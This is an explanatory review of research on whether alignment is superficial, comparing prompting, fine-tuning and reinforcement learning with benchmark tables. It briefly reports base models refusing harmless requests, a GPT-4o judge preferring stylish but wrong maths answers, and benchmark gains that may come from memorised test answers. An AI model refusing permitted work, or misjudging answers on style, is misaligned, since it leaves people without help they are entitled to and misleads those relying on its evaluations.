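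| Model | First question: URIAL | First question: tuned | Follow-up: URIAL | Follow-up: tuned | Average: URIAL | Average: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 | 6.67 | 6.85 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 | 7.11 | 7.20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 | 5.75 | 7.86 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 | 6.40 | 8.74 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 8.28 | 8.78 | 7.14 | 8.25 | 7.71 | 8.52 |
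| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 | 6.50 | 8.99 |

URIAL matched tuning on first questions only for the two models in the table that Lin and colleagues had also tested. Between the 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, the tuned model's score on first questions rose by 1.59 points, while the prompted base model's rose by only 0.10. These scores don't show whether Meta's newer tuning added something that a prompt can't supply or three examples are too few to bring out what the newer base model can do.

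Much of the deficit on follow-up questions comes from using only single exchanges as examples. When Zhao and colleagues extended the three examples to two exchanges each, Llama 3.1 8B's score on follow-ups rose from 5.31 to 6.44. The best prompt they tried reached 6.71, compared with 7.73 for the tuned model. LIMA had shown a similar improvement after training on 30 dialogues.

### How much of the work do the examples do?

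Part of URIAL's success came from the settings, such as temperature, that control how software picks each token. At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the most probable token, and at 1 it picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities. Lin and colleagues used a temperature of 0 and a penalty for repetition. Zhao and colleagues found that with these settings, Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on first questions without any examples, against 7.00 with URIAL.

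Randomness is so harmful to a base model because small chances of picking a bad token add up over a long answer. Suppose that at each position the model gives a total probability of 1% to tokens that would ruin the answer. Over 200 tokens, the chance of picking at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. At a temperature of 0, the software never picks them as long as a good token remains the most probable. Tuned models did about equally well at every setting, which suggests that tuning makes such bad continuations much less likely.

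Removing URIAL's rules did not significantly change the MT-Bench scores. To see what the examples contributed, Zhao and colleagues then changed or removed parts of them.

| In the prompt | Mistral 7B v0.2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions only | 5.90 | 4.48 |
| Answers only | 6.94 | 6.83 |
| Questions with each other's answers | 5.04 | 5.69 |
| Questions with answers to a different kind of task | 4.13 | 3.73 |
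| Questions with their own answers | 6.99 | 6.95 |

The answers alone worked almost as well as the complete examples. The base models apparently needed only a sample of what good answers look like, without seeing how each answer relates to its question, although mismatched pairs made their responses worse.

The prompt for Llama 3.1 8B had room for more than 200 examples, but the model's score on first questions stopped improving after 10 to 30 and declined slightly beyond 100. Choosing examples by their effect on the score worked better than adding more. Zhao and colleagues tried 100 candidates for a fourth example and kept the one that most improved the MT-Bench score, which raised Llama 3.1 8B from 6.95 to 7.61. Two more examples found this way raised it to 7.81, compared with 8.27 for the tuned model. Because the search used MT-Bench itself, AlpacaEval 2 is a fairer measure of the gain.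 The win rate there rose from 7.3% to 8.6% with the fourth example, then fell to 8.2% with all three added examples.

They also compared prompting and tuning with the same examples from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 that a strong model had written. On first questions, the two methods did equally well for Mistral with up to 50 examples. For Llama 3.1 8B, prompting was better with 3 to 30 examples, and tuning needed at least 2,000 to catch up. So with only a handful of good examples, prompting works at least as well as tuning on single questions, though the model has to process a longer prompt each time.

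On follow-up questions, tuning was clearly better than prompting for both models. More training examples improved the scores, even though every example was a single exchange, while more examples in the prompt lowered them below those of the unprompted base model. A prompted model seems to copy its examples quite literally, including the way each conversation ends after one answer, whereas tuning on the same text produced a more general habit of answering.

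### Following instructions without learning to

Hewitt and colleagues found that tuning models on responses alone also works. They replaced every instruction in LIMA's 1,030 examples with an empty string, so nothing in the training connected a response to a request.

They compared each model with one tuned from the same base model on the complete examples. The figures below are win rates on AlpacaEval, corrected for length, where 50% means equal quality.

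| Change to the base model | Llama 2 7B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Training on LIMA's responses alone | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Training on math word problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Training on poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Training on short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Training on recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Training on chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| Three hand-written rules, no training | 24.4% | – |

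One might suspect that the responses gave the instructions away by repeating them. Just under 10% of LIMA's responses do begin that way, but removing the repetition hardly changed the result for OLMo. A better explanation is that the base model already knows which response belongs to which instruction. Hewitt and colleagues checked how often a model gives an instruction's own response a higher probability than a good response to some other instruction:

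p(response | instruction) > p(other response | instruction)

This held 80.4% of the time for base Llama 2 and 77.4% after instruction tuning. The base model can match answers to requests, but it gives those answers a lower probability than other text, such as another question. Training on responses raises the probability of all answers, and the model's existing ability to match them to requests then makes the right one most likely.

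The results from narrow tasks are more surprising, because most of the responses in their training data would be bad answers to ordinary questions. When asked how US states got their names, the model trained on poems wrote a normal prose answer, and the one trained on recipes gave a list. The model trained on math problems still often ended unrelated answers with four hash signs and a number, as the solutions in its training data do. Only the model trained on chess failed, replying to almost everything with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is partly because games open with the same few moves, so the model learned very strongly to begin that way.

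The hand-written rules involve no training. Each rule gives scores to possible next tokens, and the scores, converted to probabilities, multiply those of the base model:

p(token) = p_base(token) × p_rules(token) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Raising a token's score by 4 multiplies its odds by e⁴, or about 55. The first rule makes the end of the text more likely as the response gets longer. The second changes the scores of 15 tokens by fixed amounts, for example making "I" and "should" less likely, because the base model used such words to refuse harmless requests. The third penalizes tokens that have already appeared. All three contributed, and without the first the win rate fell from 24.4% to 10.4%.

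A model with a 24% win rate still loses about three out of four comparisons. Of the paper's three sample answers from the rule-based model, only the one about how to play kickball is really good. The researchers also wrote the rules after studying the base model's faults, and they adjusted the scores on a separate set of prompts. The experiment supports the claim that a few simple changes can get a base model to attempt an answer, but it gives no reason to think that equally simple changes would produce good answers.

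The doubt about Qwen's pretraining data also applies to other base models. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that Llama and Mistral may have been trained on text generated by other language models. Hewitt and colleagues included OLMo because its developers had not deliberately put instruction data in its pretraining. OLMo behaved much like Llama 2, so hidden instruction data is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

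A model tuned for a single purpose, such as writing recipes, may still follow instructions on other subjects, so Hewitt and colleagues advise developers to test it for safety as if it were a general chatbot.

### Can a base model reproduce an aligned model's answers?

A base model that follows instructions might still be unable to write what an aligned model writes. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) studied this in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, using 434 questions on disputed subjects, such as "Is the gender wage gap a myth?", and 50 open-ended questions from LIMA.

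They first asked whether alignment removes useful content. Llama 2 Chat's answers to the same question varied less than the base model's, but much of the variety now appeared within single, longer answers. The base model usually answered a disputed question with yes or no, while the chat model more often presented both sides in one answer. Base answers that contained something missing from the chat model's answer were usually unhelpful.

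They then tried to get the base model to imitate the chat model. They measured similarity by word overlap, after reducing words to their stems:

similarity = number of words in both answers / number of words in either answer

If two answers each contain 100 distinct words and share 50 of them, they score 50/150, or 0.33. For each question, the researchers sampled five answers from the base model and kept the score of the one closest to the chat model's answer. For comparison, they used the average similarity between two of the chat model's own answers.

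| Llama 2 7B | Disputed questions | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, question only | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| With three of the chat model's answers as examples | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| With the same examples and a hint | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Chat model compared with itself | 0.36 | 0.34 |

Lake and colleagues conclude that current alignment methods capture the useful part of a base model's behavior without extending it. On the open-ended questions, the prompted base model's answers were about as similar to the chat model's answers as the chat model's answers were to each other.

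However, this comparison favors the base model because it uses the best of the base model's five attempts but the chat model's average. Averaged over all five hinted answers, the base model's similarity was 0.25 on disputed questions and 0.28 on open-ended ones, clearly below the chat model's 0.36 and 0.34.

The hint is a bigger problem because it summarizes, in two or three sentences, the answer that the base model is supposed to reproduce. GPT-4 wrote the summary and was told to include everything needed to write a similar answer. In the example on renewable energy, the chat model listed ten sources and the summary names all ten in the same order, so the base model only has to expand the list.

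The results for Mistral confirm that the hints supply specific content. On the open-ended questions, two answers by Mistral Instruct to the same question had an average similarity of 0.29. The base model with hints averaged 0.31 across all its attempts, so its answers were closer on average to a given Mistral Instruct answer than a second Mistral Instruct answer was. General knowledge of how Mistral Instruct writes is unlikely to explain this.

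Most of the increase in similarity came from the examples rather than the hints. For Llama 2, the three examples raised the score by 0.15 on disputed questions and 0.11 on open-ended ones, and the hint added 0.05 to each. The hint also did little for quality. The average helpfulness score GPT-4 gave on the open-ended questions rose from 4.56 with examples to 4.60 with hints, compared with 4.94 for the chat model. I find the result with examples alone more informative because it shows how much a base model can do without being told what to say.

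Even that result covers only questions without a single right answer. The researchers left out requests for code, and word overlap doesn't measure whether an argument is sound. They also argue that a model has any capacity a prompt can reliably evoke, but this is convincing only when the prompt contains much less information than the answer. At the extreme, a prompt could include the whole answer and ask the model to copy it. One remedy is to treat the prompt as a short program and count its length as part of the information needed to produce the answer.

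## Does further training teach new abilities or bring out existing ones?

Mathematics and programming problems have right answers, unlike the open-ended questions on which Lake and colleagues compared models, so they allow a stricter test of the superficial alignment hypothesis. If a model learned to solve such problems in pretraining, a few examples might be enough to bring out most of that ability. In 2024, however, researchers found that scores kept rising as the number of examples grew into the thousands. A year later, others got large gains from fewer than a thousand worked solutions, from a single problem, and even from rewards assigned at random, which can't have taught a model any mathematics.

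### How scores grow with more examples

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on one kind of task at a time. They began with 100 examples and added more until each training set ran out. The score P rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law:

P = a × D^(1/b)

Each combination of model and task has its own fitted constants a and b. If b is 5, doubling the examples multiplies the score by 2^(1/5), or about 1.15, so a model that solves 40% of problems would solve 46%. Doubling the score would take 2⁵, or 32, times as many examples.

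The last two columns below show the relative increase in score from doubling the data, calculated from their values of b.

| Task | Largest training set | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 7,500 | 9% | 15% |
| Questions that combine two facts (SubQA) | 2,700 | 9% | 9% |
| Programming (HumanEval+) | 10,000 | 3% | 4% |
| Following instructions (IFEval), tuned on instructions with many constraints | 5,000 | 6% | 8% |
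| Following instructions (IFEval), tuned on general requests | 15,000 | 3% | 5% |

Raghavendra and colleagues take this steady growth as evidence against the hypothesis. But the same formula also describes tasks on which a model hardly improves. Llama 3 8B's score on programming, for example, had nearly levelled off. Its b is 23.4, so doubling the score would take about 11 million times as many examples.

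The fits are also loose, because each curve is based on about half a dozen training-set sizes at most. In a second analysis, which compared models of different sizes, b for Llama 3 8B on mathematics was 7.28 instead of 7.66. The formula cannot hold indefinitely either, because it would put this model's GSM8K score above 100% after about 280,000 examples.

The base model mattered more than the amount of tuning data. According to the fitted curves, Llama 3 70B would solve about 69% of GSM8K after tuning on 1,000 problems, while the 8B version would solve about 62% after tuning on all 7,500.

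### When a judge prefers the wrong answers

Raghavendra and colleagues also tuned Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and compared it with the same model tuned on 1,000 examples of the test task. They measured both models' accuracy and had GPT-4o pick the better of their two answers using the LIMA paper's judging prompt.

| Test | Correct: LIMA data | Correct: task data | Judge preferred LIMA data | Judge preferred task data | Neither |
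|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% | 14.2% |
| Two-fact questions | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% | 23% |

On mathematics, GPT-4o nearly always preferred the less accurate model, which was the one tuned on LIMA. The model tuned on mathematics won just 0.24% of the comparisons, although the accuracy figures imply that it alone was right on at least 32% of the problems. It answered with short chains of sub-questions followed by a number, while the LIMA-tuned model wrote like a chatbot. GPT-4o did favor the more accurate model on the two-fact questions, so style doesn't always mislead it. Still, a preference test like LIMA's could easily miss a serious weakness in mathematics.

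Part of the accuracy gap may come from format. GSM8K's training solutions end with the final number after a fixed marker, and LIMA's data doesn't train models to do this. An automatic scorer can miss a correct answer written in an unexpected form.

To find out how much of the improvement came only from learning the format, the researchers had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of mistake. The models learned the required format from about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but errors in reasoning and arithmetic kept falling as the training set grew. The trend also held on a private set of new problems similar to GSM8K's, so the models were probably not just recalling test answers.

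The paper also reports that the total number of mistakes closely followed the number of reasoning mistakes, with an r² of 0.98 for Llama 3 8B on mathematics. This adds little evidence, since the comparison covers only four versions of the model and the r² for format mistakes was also high, at 0.93. GPT-4o sorted only wrong answers, so when a model makes fewer mistakes overall, the count in each category tends to fall too.

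### Facts from after the cutoff

The hypothesis also concerns knowledge. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after March 2023, the date they give as Llama 3 8B's knowledge cutoff, and wrote a direct question and a two-step question about each. For example, Miley Cyrus had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. The direct question asks which artist had that song, and the two-step question asks who that artist's father is.

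The experiment tested the base model and a version tuned on 2,700 older questions, which had taught it to recall a relevant fact and then reason from it. The model received the news either through tuning or in the prompt. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| How the model got the news | Base, direct | Base, two-step | Reasoning-tuned, direct | Reasoning-tuned, two-step |
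|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8 | 12 | 32 | 27 |
| Through tuning | 65 | 37 | 81 | 55 |
| In the prompt | 49 | 34 | 86 | 71 |

Tuning clearly added facts, which counts against a strict claim that all knowledge comes from pretraining, though the original hypothesis says only "almost entirely". The rise from 8% to 65% on direct questions is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers tuned the model on those same questions. The two-step questions are a better test. To answer them, the model also needed a second fact, such as the name of Cyrus's father, that it could only have learned in pretraining.

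In the first row, tuning on the older questions, which contained no news from after the cutoff, raised the score on direct questions from 8% to 32%. The tuning must have helped the model use what it already knew or make better guesses. General tuning had a similar but smaller effect. With the news in the prompt, a model tuned on LIMA's data answered 48% of the two-step questions, compared with 34% for the base model and 71% for the one tuned to reason.

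### What a rising score leaves open

Raghavendra and colleagues studied only supervised tuning, on one task at a time. They leave reinforcement learning to future work and say they don't thoroughly understand how tuning on one task affects performance on the others.

A larger problem is that a rising score doesn't show where the ability came from. Suppose a model can already use a sound method for a kind of problem but does so only 30% of the time. Training on thousands of examples might raise this to 60% without teaching the model any new method. On a graph of scores, gradually bringing out an existing ability would look the same as teaching a new one.

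In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) compared base models with their tuned versions and found the largest changes in the final layers. They suggest that tuning encodes new information the same way pretraining does, but from much less data. This doesn't settle the question either, because a model's weights have to change whether it learns a new method or starts using an old one more often.

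### Under a thousand worked solutions

In early 2025, two groups tuned the same model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on difficult problems with long, detailed solutions. *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 817 examples, and *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000. Qwen's developers had already tuned this model as an assistant, so neither group started from a base model.

| Model | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
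|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, tested by Ye and colleagues | – | 16.5% | 79.4% | 48.0% |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1% | 94.8% | 66.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, tested by Muennighoff and colleagues | – | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| s1 | 1,000 | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| s1, made to think longer | 1,000 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

These scores are now dated. DeepSeek-R1 had solved nearly all of MATH-500 by early 2025, so the test can no longer distinguish between strong models, and GSM8K's grade-school problems are easier still. AIME 2024 is harder, but R1 had already solved most of it. It also has only 30 problems, so the 10-point difference between the two groups' results for the original Qwen model amounts to three problems.

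Ye and colleagues explain their result with a hypothesis modelled on LIMA's. They argue that if a model has learned enough about a subject in pretraining, a few well-chosen solutions can show it how to use that knowledge, provided it has room to write out long reasoning. Muennighoff and colleagues also think the ability was already in the model and that their examples "just" activated it. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) repeats this interpretation of s1, calling the ability to reason "latent in pretrained weights".

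The best evidence for this view comes from a test on an older model. When Ye and colleagues used the same 817 examples to tune Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, which has the same size and design as the newer model, it scored only 10.0% on AIME and 60.4% on MATH-500. They attribute the newer model's higher scores to better pretraining data, especially in mathematics and code. However, the two models' tuning after pretraining, before this experiment, may also have differed, and the comparison doesn't include the older model's scores before it was tuned on the examples.

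Ye and colleagues give training figures only for Llama models, so it is hard to say how much mathematics Qwen2.5 was trained on. They report that Llama 2 was trained on 1.8 trillion tokens in total, and Llama 3 on 3.7 trillion for mathematical reasoning alone. LIMO's 817 training examples, each limited to 16,384 tokens, total at most about 13 million tokens.

Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model wrote the solutions for all thousand examples in s1, and an automatic grader judged only 53.6% of them correct. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the wrong ones because they wanted to capture the process of reasoning. Such data seems unlikely to have taught the model much mathematics, but it could have taught the model to write out its steps and check them.

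The model's score also improved without any further training. When the model was about to end its reasoning, the software added the word "Wait" and let it continue. Asked how many times the letter r appears in "raspberry", the model first counted two, then rechecked the word after the added "Wait" and found three. On AIME, this technique raised the score from 50.0% to 56.7%, a gain of two problems.

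### How much work went into the small sets?

Counting the 817 or 1,000 final examples leaves out most of the effort of producing them. Ye and colleagues began with tens of millions of problems and used several models, including R1, to remove those that were too easy. The solutions came from published answers, human experts and models, again including R1. All the researchers then studied the solutions to work out what made some better than others, and used rules and a language model to make the final selection.

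That selection seems to have mattered. Training on the best solutions to 500 problems gave an AIME score about 15 points higher than training on the worst. In another test, R1 wrote all the training solutions, and replacing easy problems with past AIME problems raised the AIME score by 16 points, to 51.5%. Training on 100,000 random examples from NuminaMath, a public collection with shorter solutions, lowered the original model's AIME score from 16.5% to 6.5%. The score after tuning can therefore understate what a model can do.

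Muennighoff and colleagues chose 1,000 training examples from a pool of 59,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. Training on these gave a score of 50.0% on AIME, against 36.7% for a random 1,000 from the same pool. Training on the whole pool gave 53.3%, which they present as no substantial gain over the chosen 1,000. But the test has so few problems that the 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better, so the larger set might have been considerably more useful.

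DeepSeek's distillation used much more data than s1 and reached 72.6% on AIME with a model of the same size. The two also differ in teacher and starting model, and changing the teacher alone can matter. A later version of s1 used R1's solutions instead of Gemini's, and the grader judged 63.0% of R1's solutions correct.

### Training on one problem

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts a problem, and a program gives the attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This gives the model much less information than a worked solution, which shows it what to write. Since the reward contains no solution, training can only make the model's own attempts more or less likely.

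Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small base model specialised in mathematics, on a single problem. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as after training on 1,209 problems. Its average over six mathematics tests rose from 17.6% to 35.7%, compared with 35.9% for the larger set.

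That was a geometry problem, but the researchers looked most closely at one about the pressure of wind on a sail, which raised the MATH-500 score by about as much. Its last step is to find the cube root of 2,048. The correct answer is about 12.7, but the dataset gives 12.8. Before any training, the model already answered 12.7 in 57.8% of 128 attempts and 12.8 in 6.3%. The model therefore had little to learn from the problem itself. Within 100 training steps, it gave the dataset's answer nearly every time, but its scores on other problems kept improving for much longer. After about 1,400 steps, it began to mix its solution to the sail problem with gibberish in several languages, while its answers to the test problems remained readable.

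Wang and colleagues then changed the answer that earned the reward. The table shows the best MATH-500 score during each training run.

| Training on the sail problem | MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| No training | 36.0% |
| Reward for 12.8, the dataset's answer | 74.8% |
| Reward for 12.7, the correct answer | 73.4% |
| Reward for 4, a wrong answer | 57.0% |
| Reward for 929725, an absurd answer | 64.4% |
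| No reward, only encouragement to vary the output | 63.4% |

Encouraging variety gave the model no information about mathematics, yet it accounted for 27 of the 39 points gained with the usual reward. Much of this gain probably came from correcting faults in the model's output. Before this training, when asked to solve a cubic equation, the model repeated the question, wrote "Highlight" several times and never gave an answer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that correcting such faults explains a large part of the gain, both when training on one problem and when training on the full set. Training on the sail problem still gave a clear improvement beyond what these corrections explain.

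They found both problems by first training on all 1,209 problems and ranking them by how much the model's accuracy on each varied over time. So the one-example result began with a much larger dataset. But the ranking wasn't essential, since most of the other problems they tried also raised the score by about 30 points. Problems whose answers the model almost never reached raised it by 9 or 18 points.

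Other models gained less. Training on the sail problem raised Llama 3.2 3B Instruct's score on MATH-500 from 40.8% to 45.8%, while training on the full set raised it to 43.2%. This is consistent with elicitation, because a model can gain quickly only if it has an ability it isn't using. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that one well-chosen mathematics problem can also improve reasoning in physics, chemistry and biology, and that a specially written problem combining several subjects works better.

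### Rewards that ignore the answer

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) went further and gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B rewards that had little or nothing to do with whether its answers were correct. They reported these gains on MATH-500:

| Reward given for | Gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| An incorrect answer | 24.1 |
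| Nothing (assigned at random) | 21.4 |
| The right format | 13.8 |

The gain from random rewards is the most puzzling. A random reward is as likely to go to a bad attempt as to a good one, so over many attempts the changes to the model should cancel out. *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain to clipping, a feature of the GRPO training algorithm that limits how far each update can move a token's probability.

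Clipping could favor habits the model already has. Suppose the algorithm stops pushing a token's probability once it has risen or fallen by 20%. A token with probability 0.02 hits a limit in both directions, at 0.024 and 0.016. A token with probability 0.9 can't rise by 20% without exceeding 1, so only its falls are limited, at 0.72. Random rewards then tend to make common tokens more common. One common habit of this Qwen model was to reason in the style of computer code, which seems to help it with mathematics.

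The main objection is that the model had already seen the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on noisy rewards, cites a study in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and completed 54.6% of them correctly, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The gains from random rewards also largely vanished on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's release. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that such rewards lead the model to retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. That would still be elicitation, but of memorized answers rather than mathematical ability.

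*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the gains on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that random rewards had little effect on a Llama model or eventually made it worse. It also found that the Qwen base models did much worse with their official chat template, so a score measured with the template understates what the model could do before training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise a similar complaint about several papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model with a good prompt, which requires no training.

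Some later evidence is harder to explain by contamination. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's output is, and that the paper's training data didn't overlap with Qwen's. This doesn't fully answer the contamination objection, which is about the test problems, but *Checking the Checkers* also describes gains on models outside the Qwen family.

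In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers trained a version of OLMo 2 on strings of random tokens instead of mathematics problems and decided its rewards by coin toss. The results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the random tokens, and the researchers saw the same pattern with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They suggest that the instruction prompts useful behavior, which some of the random updates then reinforce.

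*Checking the Checkers* concludes that the cause is still unresolved, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. Whatever the cause, a gain on an old benchmark is weak evidence that the model learned anything from the reward.

### Can the original model catch up with more attempts?

One way to look for a new ability is to give the base model many attempts. If it never solves a problem that the trained model can solve, training probably added something. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

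pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A benchmark score is an average over problems, so it can rise even as a model gets worse at some of them. For example, a base model might solve each of ten problems 10% of the time. If, after training, it solves six of them 90% of the time and never solves the other four, its score rises from 10% to 54%.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 54% |
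| 8 | 57% | 60% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 60% |

The trained model does far better with a single attempt, but the base model overtakes it when both get nine or more. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found this pattern across several model families and training algorithms, on tests of mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. It also found that the base models could already produce the trained models' lines of reasoning. It concludes that this kind of reinforcement learning makes good solutions more frequent without extending what the model can solve.

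Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would get a given problem right at least once in 256 attempts about 23% of the time. Lucky guesses are a weaker explanation for high pass@k in programming, where a solution has to pass tests.

A high pass@k is also useful only if someone can pick out the correct attempt. Muennighoff and colleagues took the most common answer from up to 64 attempts by the original Qwen model, and these answers were still less accurate than s1's. A user without an answer key would benefit a good deal from a model that is right the first time.

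In the same study, distillation did introduce new reasoning patterns and extended what the student could solve. This complicates the usual interpretation of LIMO and s1, because models wrote all of s1's solutions and many of LIMO's candidate solutions. Training on even a small set of examples might have given Qwen part of a teacher's method as well as bringing out abilities it already had.

### Replies and the dispute in 2026

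The pass@k result may depend on how researchers train the model. Reinforcement learning works only if the model sometimes succeeds. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and makes eight attempts each time the problem comes up. It will succeed, on average, only once in every 1,250 times the problem comes up, so a short run would probably end before the model had learned anything from it. If practice on easier problems first raised the success rate to one in a hundred, at least one of the eight attempts would succeed about 8% of the time, giving the model successes to learn from. Longer runs and a planned order of problems might therefore lead to solutions that the base model would almost never find. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a planned order can take a model beyond its base.

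Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. Suppose training raises a model's success rate on a problem from one in 10,000 to one in two. The base model would need nearly 7,000 attempts to have an even chance of solving it, so for most users the trained model can do something the base model couldn't. Language models give almost any text some small probability, so being able to write the solution in principle is a weak reason to say the base model had the ability all along.

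In October 2026, researchers still disagreed about whether further training teaches new abilities or brings out existing ones. The subtitle of *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes the contribution of reinforcement learning as "a few decisions the base model would not make". That is compatible with earlier studies, which counted few changed tokens.

Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote *Spurious Rewards*, is also a critic of the superficial alignment hypothesis. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026), he and Raghavendra both take the hypothesis to imply that a model with the knowledge for a task should reach its best performance very easily. Since models need a lot of post-training to reach that point on many tasks, Lambert and Raghavendra conclude that the hypothesis is incomplete.

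This criticism is compatible with *Spurious Rewards*, which attributes the gains from random rewards to habits the model learned in pretraining, if bringing out an ability can take a great deal of training. It would then be true that much of the ability comes from pretraining, as the hypothesis states, but a small set of examples would not generally be enough to bring it out. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that "enough" has no clear meaning until someone specifies how well a model has to perform.

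## How could one measure whether alignment is superficial?

Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose measuring how superficial alignment is by the length, in bits, of the shortest program that brings a pretrained model to a given score. In their experiments, a large base model solved 72% of grade-school mathematics problems with a program of about 545 bytes, roughly the size of 90 words of plain text. This result supports the superficial alignment hypothesis, but a program's length doesn't measure how much work it took to find.

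### Why the dispute needed a definition

Supporters of the superficial alignment hypothesis have offered evidence that is hard to compare. Some count training examples, such as LIMA's thousand. Others count trained weights, since LoRA can adapt a model by training less than 1% as many weights as the model has. A third group points to prompts such as URIAL, which change no weights. Examples, weights and text have no common unit, so it was unclear which change was the smallest.

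Critics such as Raghavendra and Lambert also apply a stricter standard by asking what it takes to reach a model's best score. Suppose a model's score rises from 20% to 70% after ten examples, but the model needs ten thousand more to reach 80%. A supporter would stress that ten examples were enough to gain 50 points, while a critic would stress that the last 10 points took ten thousand more.

### Task complexity

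In this framework, a task T consists of a set of possible inputs, the probability of each one, and a rule that scores the answers. For grade-school mathematics, the rule gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A program's score is its average over the inputs. The complexity of the task at performance δ is

C(T_δ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T

The program has to contain everything it needs. For δ = 90% on word problems it would presumably be very long, because it would have to handle language, planning and arithmetic. Now suppose the program can also use the weights θ of a pretrained model, which don't count toward its length:

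C(T_δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T with access to θ

Access to the weights can't make the task more complex, since a program is free to ignore them. The difference between the two lengths is the information that the model contains about the task:

I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

The hypothesis is then that many tasks of practical interest are complex without the model, but that with it a short program reaches a high score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no principled cut-off for "short" or "high", so they plot the best score they reached at each program length. People who disagree about which points on the curve count as "superficial" can still refer to the same measurements.

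### How examples, adapters and prompts become programs

Each program is a Python script plus any data or weights that it loads. Standard software libraries are free, and everything else counts.

One kind of program contains training examples and fine-tunes the model on them before answering. The model compresses the examples, using log₂(1/p) bits for a token to which it gives probability p. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and a token with probability 1/1,000 takes about ten, so text the model already expects takes few bits to store. Another kind of program stores the weights of an adapter such as LoRA, usually at 16 bits each. A third kind stores a compressed prompt and puts it before every question.

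Prompts generally gave the best scores among the shortest programs, training examples among medium-length ones, and adapters among the longest. Measuring length in bits also allows a comparison with an earlier method, which compressed the effect of fine-tuning to about one bit per weight. For a model with 3 billion weights, that is still 3 billion bits, a hundred times the size of the largest training set in these experiments.

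All the measured lengths are upper bounds, because any program that works shows that the complexity is no greater than its own length. No general procedure can find the shortest program, so failing to find a shorter one does not prove that none exists. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also had no good way to estimate C(T_δ), the complexity without a model, so they could not calculate I(T_δ; θ). They tried the same methods on a copy of Olmo3 7B with random weights. Its best score on GSM8K was 1.1%, compared with 67.6% for the pretrained version, so the short programs depend on pretraining.

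### From 545 bytes to 6.2 gigabytes

The experiments used the open models SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3 7B and Olmo3 32B as they were after the first stage of pretraining. Without adaptation, they solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems. The table shows some of the results after adaptation. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a reference, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Pretrained model | Task | Length of program | Score |
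|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3 32B | GSM8K | 4,358 bits (545 bytes) | 72.2% |
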